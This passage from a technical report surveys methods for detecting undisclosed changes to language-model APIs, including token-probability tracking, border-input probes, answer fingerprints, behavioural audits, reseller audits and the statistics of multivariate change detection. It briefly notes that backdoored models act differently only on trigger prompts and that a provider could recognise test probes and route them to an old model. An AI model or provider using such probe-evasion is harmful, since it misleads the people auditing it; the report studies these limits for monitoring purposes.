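| Model equality testing, which compares 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the benchmark is its lower cost. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on one conversation, but it did much worse on LoRA fine-tuning, which needs fewer computing resources and changed the weights about 3,000 times less in one step.

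Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each a single model served by a single provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

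The live rule was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It compared each 24-hour window with the one before, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would almost certainly go unreported. A gradual release might too, because a change that spreads evenly over a week moves the average by only a seventh of its full size from day to day.

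### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their later method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to start the answer.

The model gives each token a score and chooses a token with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score and an update raises one of their scores by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, and an operator would need tens of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 88%, and at 0.001 to practically 100%. But if one token scores clearly higher than the rest, a low temperature makes the update hard to detect, because the model keeps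 choosing that token after the update.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove this in general for small changes in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. How easily a test can detect such a change depends on the ratio of the randomness in the choice of token to the square of the temperature. When tokens tie for most likely, the randomness stays constant as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. When a single token is most likely, the randomness vanishes faster than the square of the temperature, so the ratio falls to zero. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like ties.

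B3IT finds border inputs by sending many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those whose first output token varies. It then samples each one 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

For a prompt with two possible tokens, the test measures how far one token's share of the answers has moved from the reference. If the reference is an even split, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to a single prompt a quarter of the time, but to all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. Averaging over several prompts therefore matters more than sampling one prompt many times.

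In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that also used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67, about thirty times as much. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 live endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them within 1,000 prompts. They monitored an earlier set of 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The researchers counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule excludes brief disturbances but delays detection by at least four days. The method fails when a provider hides the model's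 reasoning, as happened on two endpoints, because the first visible token then comes after the reasoning.

### Comparing whole answers

B3IT may need a new search after each change, because the ties may have moved. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by sending the same set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests for each fingerprint and converts the answers to embeddings. It measures the difference between two sets of answers to the same prompt by the energy distance:

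2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers)

If the model has not changed, the three averages are equal apart from sampling error, so the energy distance is close to zero. The system adds up the energy distances for all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling answers between the two fingerprints.

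The system compares each new fingerprint with the same baseline fingerprint and accumulates the p-values as betting evidence. One standard conversion turns a p-value p into a score of 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 5, and one of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Evidence of a small change can build up over many fingerprints. When it passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline. A shared baseline has the same weakness as a small calibration sample, since an unusual first fingerprint makes all later p-values too low.

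Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves. They changed the model family, the version, the software that ran the model, the numerical precision of its weights and the temperature. Every change except the one in temperature triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. That was 18 hours in the experiment, which ran one fingerprint an hour, but it would take more than two days with one every three hours.

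In December 2025 the system reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Providers rarely confirm alarms. A month earlier, nearly every fingerprint of the same model at another provider, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm. Such an endpoint has no stable baseline, and a user can learn little else from a list of its changes.

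### Allowing for small changes

The methods above react to any difference in the output. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* instead tests one behaviour, such as toxicity, and lets the auditor ignore small changes in it. For each prompt, a scoring program rates the baseline model's answer, b, and the current model's answer, b′. The auditor's wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by

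[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart, and ε is the tolerance. The test reports a change when wealth reaches 20, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The tolerance works because it makes the bet slightly unfavourable. If no permitted network can separate the average scores by more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The paper suggests setting ε by measuring a difference that the auditor would accept. For toxicity, it used the distance between two runs of the same model with different sampling settings (0.0038), and for translation, it used the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt (0.0072).

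With no tolerance, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered toxic versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts. It detected more heavily altered versions sooner. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. With the translation tolerance, the test nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model after 100 prompts.

A user can't query the old model after a silent update, so they have to collect the baseline answers beforehand. The tolerance, ε, makes the test slow to detect a late change because it shrinks the wealth before the change happens. If the scores never differ, an ε of 0.0038 reduces the wealth to 2% of its starting value after 1,000 prompts. An operator who ran the test continuously would need to keep starting new bets, as an e-detector does.

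### Testing one linguistic feature at a time

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used the features closest to those in this report's examples. They repeatedly asked models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured properties such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They tested each feature with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. They combined features either by requiring stronger evidence from each one (the Bonferroni correction) or by pooling the p-values of three of them (Fisher's method).

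The experiment imitated a change in the middle of data collection by replacing a growing share of one OpenAI model's texts with texts from its successor. The table shows how often each test detected a given difference in that share with 11,000 texts per sample.

| Test | 10 points | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Sentiment alone | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
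| All features, with the Bonferroni correction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Joint test of word count, sentiment and vocabulary | 100% | 0% | 0% | Not run |

With 22,000 texts, word count detected 84% of two-point differences. This result is specific to this pair of models, whose answers evidently differed in length, and an operator would not know in advance which feature to choose. The Bonferroni version did almost as well without that knowledge. The joint test did worse than word count alone, which supports keeping separate charts for important features alongside a multivariate test such as VC*. However, VC* works quite differently from this joint test.

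Dima and colleagues also added a line to a model's system prompt that called it the "darkest and saddest" model and told it to ignore the line. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A cheerful version of the line also lowered the average, to 0.48. A monitor that tested only for changes in the expected direction would have missed this second drop.

### Audits of resellers

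Related tests check whether a reseller provides the model it advertises. The auditor sends the same prompts to the reseller and to a trusted source, then compares the answers. A user could instead test for silent updates by comparing an endpoint's current answers with stored answers it gave earlier.

Model equality testing, introduced by Gao and colleagues, compares the two sets of answers character by character or token by token. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found differences from the reference in 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper audit, which asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the shares of each choice form a fingerprint. The audit asks five such questions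 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. It runs a chi-squared test for each question and combines the p-values so that strong evidence from one question is enough to flag a difference. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested the audit on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per run. However, it often rejected the right model when the reseller added a system prompt or changed the temperature. For GPT-6 Sol, each of the larger changes in settings led to rejection every time.

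An auditor checking resellers for fraud has to avoid rejecting honest endpoints. Wang and colleagues found that model equality testing rejected 67% of honest endpoints with an added system prompt. Their own test, which has the model choose between equivalent tools (for example, several calendar programs), rejected only 7%. But somebody looking for silent updates wants to detect system prompt changes, such as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code. A test that is robust to such changes may suit a buyer checking a reseller but be a poor monitor of product behaviour.

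### Changes that the probes never meet

A test prompt only measures a model's behaviour through the channel used to send it. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, both through the API and on the public website. The table shows the average ratings for two versions of xAI's Grok.

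| Model and date | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4, 8 to 11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 23 to 24 November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 14 to 15 February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |

API probes would have missed both changes on the website. In the first, the ratings became higher and far more uniform, with their standard deviation falling from 30.6 to 2.0. The last average is less reliable because 13 of the 15 answers were zero and the other two were 40 and 42. xAI published no explanation for the November change, though Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts.

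Test prompts can be sent through the product itself, as Scarso and colleagues did by hand, with two accounts for each model and a new chat for every run. This works for a change that affects every conversation, such as a length limit. But the reasoning bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test would have caught it only if someone had thought to include such a pause. *An Auditing Test* has the same limitation with backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Logs cover whatever users do, including situations nobody planned to test.

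One-token probes can also miss changes in answer length. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in their first paper that a provider could shorten answers without affecting the first token, for example by making the model more likely to stop. They argue that such changes are rare because most updates alter parameters that also affect the first token.

A change may also affect only some requests. Faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Suppose a border input had previously split evenly between two answers, and every affected request now returned the same one. The overall split would move only to 58% against 42%, which would be hard to detect with 15 requests a day. Larger samples help, but if the provider assigns users to versions by account, test prompts sent from an account in the unaffected group will never detect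 the change.

### Probes that a provider can recognise

A provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model, since few customers send the single letter "x" every hour and ask for one token in return. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A provider can also obstruct the method without meaning to deceive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

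Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, make their prompts harder to spot by using ones that resemble ordinary use and sending each only once. They generate many answers to each prompt on their own copy of the model, score these and the API's answer by how predictable the words are, and note where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. The method needs a local copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models.

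*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with obscure factual questions that the model consistently answers the same way, right or wrong. The auditor can generate new questions whenever the old ones become known. The method detected all 155 substitutions in its main test and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in a field study. Fang and colleagues do not claim that it would defeat a provider able to recognise every question. The risk of such evasion is greatest with a reseller that profits from substituting a cheaper model. A provider that forgets to announce an update has little reason to hide it from probes.

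### Changes that users would not notice

The most sensitive methods detect differences that may have no effect on anyone's work. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) detected differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and attributes them to the precision of the stored weights and to low-level software. Some of these differences may reduce quality, which the test does not measure. Parasail's change of hardware also triggered an alarm, with no evidence that users were worse off.

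*Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al.) accepts small changes but says that providers should disclose them so that users can check their own applications. It treats log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that tells an operator when to run a more expensive one. This is reasonable if the second check measures something the operator cares about. The behavioural audit could be that second check, because its tolerance applies to a score such as toxicity rather than to token probabilities, although it needs hundreds of full answers. If a second model assigns the score, the operator also has to check that model, for instance against fixed answers that people have labelled.

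An operator could also supply data for VC* by sending a fixed set of prompts every hour and recording answer lengths, refusals and scores as one vector. With 50 features, the observations would outnumber the features after 51 hours instead of 51 days. Variation in users' requests would no longer affect the baseline, though daily cycles in server load might. Nobody has published a test of this combination. It would still miss changes that appear only in real use, so a firm that depends on a product's behaviour in long sessions still needs its logs.

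## What happens when features outnumber observations?

An operator who averages logs by day and tracks 50 features has fewer observations than features for the first seven weeks. The shortage returns after every alarm, because VC* deletes the old history when it restarts. With so few days, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the operator cannot compute Hotelling's T² or the unregularised form of VC*.

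### Why the matrix has no inverse

Suppose there are two features, word count and score, but only two days of data. One day has 280 words and a score of 6.8, and the other has 320 words and a score of 7.2. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and there is no variation at right angles to the line. Σ⁻¹ divides by the variation in each direction, so here it would divide by zero. An ordinary third day with 310 words and a score of 7.0 would be infinitely far from normal because it lies slightly off the line.

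If the number of features p exceeds n0 − 1, where n0 is the number of baseline observations, at least one combination of features has an estimated variance of exactly zero. This is because the n0 deviations from the baseline mean add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others and they span at most n0 − 1 independent directions. With one observation per day, an operator with 50 features therefore needs at least 51 baseline days to avoid this.

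Even 51 days are far too few. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out that a covariance matrix has p(p + 1)/2 free entries, which is 1,275 for 50 features. With the 50 means, the operator has to estimate 1,325 unknowns from 51 × 50 = 2,550 numbers, fewer than two per unknown.

### Why it is unreliable long before that

A permutation threshold accounts for the average inflation of the estimated inverse covariance matrix, but not for its random errors. Cosmologists face the same problem because they often estimate covariance matrices from a limited number of simulations. They correct the average inflation with a factor that *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* made standard, but *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026) notes that random noise remains. This noise does more harm than the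 average inflation because it affects some directions much more than others.

*Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) measured this unevenness. If all features are independent with a variance of 1, every direction has a variance of 1 and should get the same weight. But the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated variance approaches (1 + √y)²/(1 − √y)² in large samples, where y is the number of features per observation. Hotelling's T² divides by these variances once, while VC* divides by them twice, which squares the ratio.

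| Features per observation, y | Largest weight relative to smallest, T² | The same for VC* with no regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1,150 |
| 0.93 | 3,039 | 9.2 million |

At y = 0.5 (two observations per feature), VC* would give one direction over a thousand times the weight of another purely by chance.

Bai and Saranadasa also worked out how much power this costs Hotelling's test. Its signal relative to its noise is proportional to

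D² √(1 − y) / √(2p)

where D² is again the squared size of the shift. The factor √(1 − y) falls to zero as p approaches the number of observations. They proposed a test without an inverse, which adds up the squared differences between the two groups' means and subtracts the amount expected by chance. Its power has no such factor.

One simulation compared Hotelling's test with an alternative test on 45 observations in two groups. With 40 independent features and a difference between the groups equivalent to 0.3 standard deviations in every feature, Hotelling's test detected the difference 17% of the time and the alternative detected it 98% of the time. With only 4 features and a shift of the same standardised size, the figures were 77% and 86%. Hu and Bai (2016), in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance*, attribute the gap to the many entries of the covariance matrix Σ that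 Hotelling's test has to estimate, which it cannot do well.

### Shrinking the correlations

VC* has an adjustable remedy. Martin and colleagues replace the estimated covariance matrix with

V^½ [(1 − φ)R + φI] V^½

Here V is a diagonal matrix of the estimated variances, R is the matrix of estimated correlations, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every correlation between different features by 1 − φ. Setting φ = 0 gives the ordinary estimate, and setting φ = 1 sets those correlations to zero.

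In the earlier example of answer length and a judge's score, the variances were 1,600 and 0.25 and the correlation was 0.8. The covariance is 16 at φ = 0, 8 at φ = 0.5 and 0 at φ = 1. The table shows the effect on two days, both 1.5 standard deviations from normal in each feature. Answers are long on both days, but the score is poor on the odd day and good on the ordinary one.

| φ | Correlation used | T² of the odd day | T² of the ordinary day | Weight of odd relative to ordinary in VC* |
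|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Halving the correlation removes most of the contrast in VC*, so the choice of φ matters a great deal. When there are at least as many days as features, Martin and colleagues choose it by a search:

1. Start with φ = 0.9.
2. Use the estimated mean and covariance to generate the distribution of the test statistic when nothing has changed.
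3. Find the shift variance τ that VC* would detect with 80% power.
4. Keep that τ and compute the power for φ = 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9.
5. Adopt the φ with the highest power and return to step 2. Stop after five rounds, or when the same value wins twice in a row.

The search for φ relies on the same estimates that φ is meant to correct. If those estimates are poor, the search finds the best φ for data that do not resemble the real logs.

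When p exceeds T, Martin and colleagues skip the search and set φ to 1. This discards all the information about how features vary together, which is the main reason to use a multivariate test. It is also more drastic than necessary, because any φ above zero makes the matrix invertible if every feature varies. No direction can then have a variance below φ on the standardised scale. With 50 independent features and 26 baseline days, φ = 0.5 would limit the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance to about 7.

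The rule is also wrong to compare p with T, because the baseline contains only the k − 1 days before the candidate. With 50 features, the search begins on day 50, when the baselines contain between 42 and 48 days. The seven candidates do not all have the 51 days that φ = 0 requires until day 59.

### The cost of ignoring correlations

Setting φ to 1 reduces power when features are correlated. Martin and colleagues compared VC* with VC on 15 features, and both tests lost much of their power because they ignored correlations of 0.5 or 0.8.

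We can calculate how much information the test loses by comparing the average of G after a change with its random variation. G is the part of VC* that measures how consistent the days after a change are with one another. We assume that the baseline is known exactly and that each feature's shift is drawn independently, as in the VC* model. The table gives the result relative to independent features.

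| Correlation between every pair | Test ignores it | Test knows it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 4.8 |

When features are correlated, their random errors don't average out, so a test that ignores the correlations has more trouble detecting a change. A test that accounts for them can detect the change more easily because most random shifts break the usual pattern among the features. At a correlation of 0.8, the two tests differ by a factor of 15.

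The advantage of using correlations depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an update raises all 15 features by the same amount and their correlations are 0.5. The features usually rise and fall together, so a test that uses the correlations gives this shift little weight, and its signal drops to less than a hundredth of what it would be with independent features. On the same measure, a test that ignores the correlations keeps 0.47 of its signal. Using the correlations helps when a change breaks the usual pattern, such as longer answers with worse scores.

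This also qualifies Bai and Saranadasa's case against using the inverse covariance matrix. Suppose that, in their setting with 40 features and 45 observations, every correlation is 0.5 and the shifts cancel out across features. By their formulas, Hotelling's test then has 1.7 times the signal of their own test.

At φ = 1, VC* can also barely detect an update that changes only the correlations. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8, and an update removes it without changing either feature's mean or variance. With the correct Σ, the average of dᵀΣ⁻²d rises from 5.6 to 25.3. With the correlation in Σ set to zero, the average is 2 both before and after the update.

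*Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (Li and Li, 2019) describes a test for such changes. It multiplies two observations together feature by feature, adds up the products and squares the total. The average result depends on the covariance matrices of both observations, so comparing pairs from the same period with pairs from different periods reveals a change. The test does not require inverting a covariance matrix and works with any number of features, although its theory fails when all features are strongly and equally correlated. The test in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (Bao, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) inverts the baseline covariance matrix, so it needs more baseline observations than features. Both tests assume that the means stay constant, so an operator would have to run either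 one alongside a test for shifts in the means.

### One large shift or many small ones

Without the full covariance matrix, an operator can combine the features in two simple ways. They can add up the squared deviations, as VC* essentially does at φ = 1, or take the largest deviation. The sum is better for dense shifts, and the largest deviation is better for sparse ones.

Suppose there are 200 independent features with a known baseline, and 20 observations since the update. Each feature's average over those observations gives a z-score. If nothing has changed, the sum of the 200 squared z-scores has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, so the standardised sum is the total minus 200, divided by 20.

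| Change | Standardised sum | z-score of a shifted feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature shifts by 1 standard deviation | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| All 200 shift by 0.2 standard deviations | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The threshold of 3.7 includes a correction for checking 200 features. On average, the sum misses the sparse change and the largest z-score misses the dense one. An operator can run both checks and allow each half the false alarms, which raises the single-feature threshold only from 3.7 to 3.8.

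A short baseline weakens both checks. If the operator estimates means and variances from 25 observations, the z-score for the sparse change falls to about 3.3 while its threshold rises to about 4.3, so that check will usually miss it. The standardised sum for the dense change falls to about 4, which is still clear evidence.

The largest z-score has an advantage when the correlations between features are unknown, because its threshold of 3.7 keeps false alarms below 5% whatever they are. That threshold is stricter than necessary if many features are near-duplicates. The sum needs a threshold that accounts for the correlations. Bai and Saranadasa's test, which relies on a normal approximation, had a false-alarm rate of 7.4% instead of 5% when every pair of the 40 features had a correlation of 0.5. The permutation threshold in VC* avoids this problem.

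### Combining both in a live monitor

Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, built a sequential test that covers both kinds of shift. It runs several CUSUMs on each feature, each tuned to a different size of shift. The time since a CUSUM last stood at zero suggests how long ago a change may have begun. The program adds up every other feature over the same period and standardises the totals. It then computes three statistics:

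- The largest single-feature CUSUM responds to a change concentrated in one feature.
- The sum of all the squared totals responds to dense changes.
- The sum of only the large squared totals, with the small ones set to zero, suits changes in between.

An alarm goes off when any of the three passes its threshold. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 independent features with thresholds set for an average run length of 5,000. The table gives the mean detection delay in observations for a total shift of one standard deviation.

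| Features that shift | Largest CUSUM | Sum of large totals | Sum of all totals | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 47 | 74 | 39 |
| 10 | 70 | 52 | 73 | 50 |
| 100 | 170 | 95 | 75 | 73 |

The combined test detected changes at least as fast as the best of the three individual statistics in every row. In the paper's theory, the boundary between sparse and dense changes is at about √p affected features, where p is the total number of features. That is about 10 features out of 100, or 14 out of 200.

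The simulations also show how much additional features delay detection. Chen and colleagues raised the number of features from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the total shift at one standard deviation. The delay rose from 47 observations to 67 when the change affected five features, and from 74 to 361 when it was spread over all of them. An operator can therefore add speculative features with fairly little extra delay if the next update is likely to affect only a few features strongly.

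Two of the methods compared with the new test used at most the last 200 observations. They did about as well as the new test on large shifts but much worse on small ones. To detect a total shift of a quarter of a standard deviation across 100 features, they needed about 3,400 and 3,600 observations, compared with 1,006 for the new test. Chen and colleagues explain that evidence of a small shift cannot build up beyond the window. The seven-day window in VC* has the same drawback.

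However, the method does not solve the covariance problem, because it assumes independent features with a known baseline mean. For correlated features, Chen and colleagues suggest estimating Σ from a training sample and using it to remove the correlations before running the test. This requires an inverse, so an operator with few observations would need to know something about the structure of Σ, such as that only neighbouring features are correlated. In their test on earthquake data from 39 sensors, the alarm came 9.8 seconds after the earthquake, and the first waves took about eight of those seconds to travel the 50 km to the sensors. Four minutes of recordings gave them over 3,800 baseline observations, about 100 times the number of sensors. A firm with a month of daily averages has fewer observations than features.

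### Better estimates of the correlations

An operator who wants to keep some information about correlations can use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Sample estimates overstate the largest variances and understate the smallest. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage keeps the sample's directions but corrects the variance along each one, using a formula based on all the sample variances. φ instead moves every standardised variance towards 1 by the same proportion.

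Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, prove that one version of Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage gives a CUSUM the shortest delay among methods of this type, when p and the number of observations grow together and the false-alarm rate goes to zero. In that limit, the delay is proportional to

1 / (difference between new and old behaviour − error in the estimate)

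The estimation error and the real change are both measured as a divergence, which is how far apart two distributions are, divided by the number of features. If the error is half as large as the change, the detection delay is twice what it would be with no error. As the error approaches the size of the change, the delay grows without limit.

The result supports careful shrinkage but doesn't settle the choice for VC*. Malinas and colleagues treat the baseline as known and shrink the covariance matrix estimated from recent data, whereas VC* needs a better estimate of the baseline. They give no simulations, so it is unclear how well the theorem applies to 30 or 60 days of data. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage would at least save the operator from searching for φ, but Martin and colleagues did not compare the two.

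Another approach is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix S before inverting it, giving S + λI. *RAPTT* (2014) describes a regularised Hotelling test from protein research that does this. For standardised features, this is equivalent to shrinking with φ, since (1 − φ)R + φI is a multiple of R + λI with λ = φ/(1 − φ). A φ of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and a φ of 0.9 to λ = 9. Findings on regularised Hotelling tests are therefore relevant to φ, although VC* uses the inverse twice.

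If only a few correlations between features matter, the operator can estimate just those. *A Pairwise Hotelling Method for Testing High-Dimensional Mean Vectors* (Hu, Tong and Genton, 2020) calculates Hotelling's statistic for each strongly correlated pair of features and adds the squared t-statistics of the remaining features. Each pair requires only one correlation, which the operator can estimate reasonably well from 30 days of data if it is strong. For example, an operator could pair answer length with the judge's score, or files read per edit with edits to unread files. The operator should choose the pairs from knowledge of the product or from older data, because 50 features form 1,225 possible pairs, and some of them will look strongly correlated in a short sample by chance.

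### Fewer dimensions

The remaining option is to reduce the number of features, p. Bai and Saranadasa's formula suggests how far. If the features are independent and all shift by the same amount, D² is proportional to p, and the signal-to-noise ratio of Hotelling's test is proportional to √(p(1 − p/n)), where n is the number of observations. This ratio is highest when p is half of n. With 40 observations, 20 features are best, 30 are no better than 10, and 38 give only half the ratio that 10 give.

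Real features are not equally informative, so the best number of features is often lower. Word count, token count and character count measure almost the same thing, so dropping two of them loses little. But the operator might drop the only feature that an update affects. Kaplan's retrained models changed in only a few dimensions, so this could easily happen. Keeping a separate chart for each dropped feature reduces this risk without requiring any correlations.

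Combining features avoids having to choose among them. The usual method, principal component analysis, keeps the combinations that vary most in the baseline, but these are often the wrong ones for finding an unusual pattern. In the two-feature example, the first principal component is high when length and score are both high. The odd day, with a long answer and a poor score, is exactly average on this component, so a monitor that kept only this component would miss it.

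Random combinations do not have this bias. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) projects the data at random onto fewer dimensions than there are observations and runs Hotelling's test on the result. But a random projection discards most of the shift. With 200 independent features and 30 observations, the best choice is about 15 dimensions, which retain 7.5% of the squared shift on average. By the formula above, the test has about a fifth of the signal of a simple sum of squares. Random projection makes sense only if the correlations are strong enough to make up for this loss.

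The embeddings used in the betting experiments had 384 dimensions, so embeddings alone do not help with a small sample. The learned classifier reduced them to a single score.

### Choosing a method by sample size

If p is far below n0, the operator can use the estimated correlations. Ten baseline observations per feature are a reasonable minimum for Hotelling's test. VC* needs more, or a moderate φ, because even at ten per feature its weights vary by a factor of 14 through chance alone. At ten per feature, fifty features need 500 observations, which is over 16 months of daily averages but about three weeks of hourly ones. Switching to hourly averages is often the easiest solution for a firm with enough traffic, but averages from nearby hours tend to be similar, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 independent observations.

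Operators need to take the most care when p is near n0, because the inverse exists and software will usually compute it without an error message. They should not use unregularised T² or VC* here. If the features include close relationships that an update might break, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage or a φ well above zero can preserve some of that information. Otherwise it is safer to cut the number of features to less than half of n0, or to use a sum of squares without the inverse.

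If p exceeds n0, as in the first weeks of daily monitoring, VC* with φ = 1 is a sensible test for dense shifts. The operator should add a check on the largest single-feature deviation to catch sparse shifts, and a pairwise test for the two or three relationships that matter most. Together these tests will still miss many moderate changes when the baseline is only two or three weeks long. Martin and colleagues caution that power remains limited with many features and few days, and that the regularised matrix may not reflect the true covariances.

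## Can false alarms be held down over months of testing?

At a significance level of 0.05, a test raises a false alarm on one in 20 unchanged data sets. If an operator repeated the test every day and the results were independent, the average run length before a false alarm would be 1/0.05, or 20 days, and the chance of at least one false alarm within 90 days would be 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%. To keep that chance at 5%, the operator would have to run each test at a level of 0.00057.

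Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, prove that the 1/α rule holds for a chart that checks each observation separately against known limits, however many features there are and however they are correlated. The first false alarm usually comes sooner than the average wait. When that average is 20 days, half of all operators get their first one within 14.

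Each of VC*'s daily tests uses nearly the same data as the one before, so false alarms cluster and fewer operators get one than if the tests were independent. Suppose a test compares the average of the last seven days with a known mean. Ninety days contain 12 non-overlapping weeks, and testing only those weeks gives a 46% chance of a false alarm. Testing every day raises the chance to roughly 80%. VC*'s permutation threshold accounts for comparing up to seven candidate change points on the same day, but not for repeating the test each day.

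### The smartphone data

Martin and colleagues ran the daily procedure on 43 segments of data from their 41 patients. Each segment covered at least 14 days and had no more than three missing days in a row. They filled the missing days by interpolation, removed weekday effects, and then applied all four methods every day with permutation thresholds at the 0.05 level.

| Method | Change points found | Patients with at least one |
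|---|---|---|
| VC* | 99 | 31 |
| Hotelling's T² | 31 | 17 |
| Crosier's CUSUM | 32 | 15 |
| Sample divergence | 33 | 17 |

Martin and colleagues note that these counts are consistent with their simulations, in which VC* had the highest power. They also concede that the large number for VC* "likely reflects the use of a fixed threshold applied repeatedly over time". At 5% per test, 1,980 independent tests (46 days of testing per segment) would produce 99 false alarms. So a few months of data from each patient could produce this many change points by chance.

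Repeated testing alone does not explain why VC* raised three times as many alarms as the others, since all four methods used the same threshold. Part of the difference may come from how much successive tests overlap. Hotelling's test picks out the most unusual single day of the past week, and the same day can remain the most unusual for a week, so seven tests in a row may give similar results.

The methods hardly agreed on when changes happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.02, between VC* and the CUSUM, to 0.15, between Hotelling's T² and the CUSUM. If this score is the number of shared change points divided by the number of distinct ones, VC* and the CUSUM shared only two or three. VC* found so many more change points than the CUSUM that their score could not have exceeded 0.32, but tests that mostly detected real changes should still have agreed more often.

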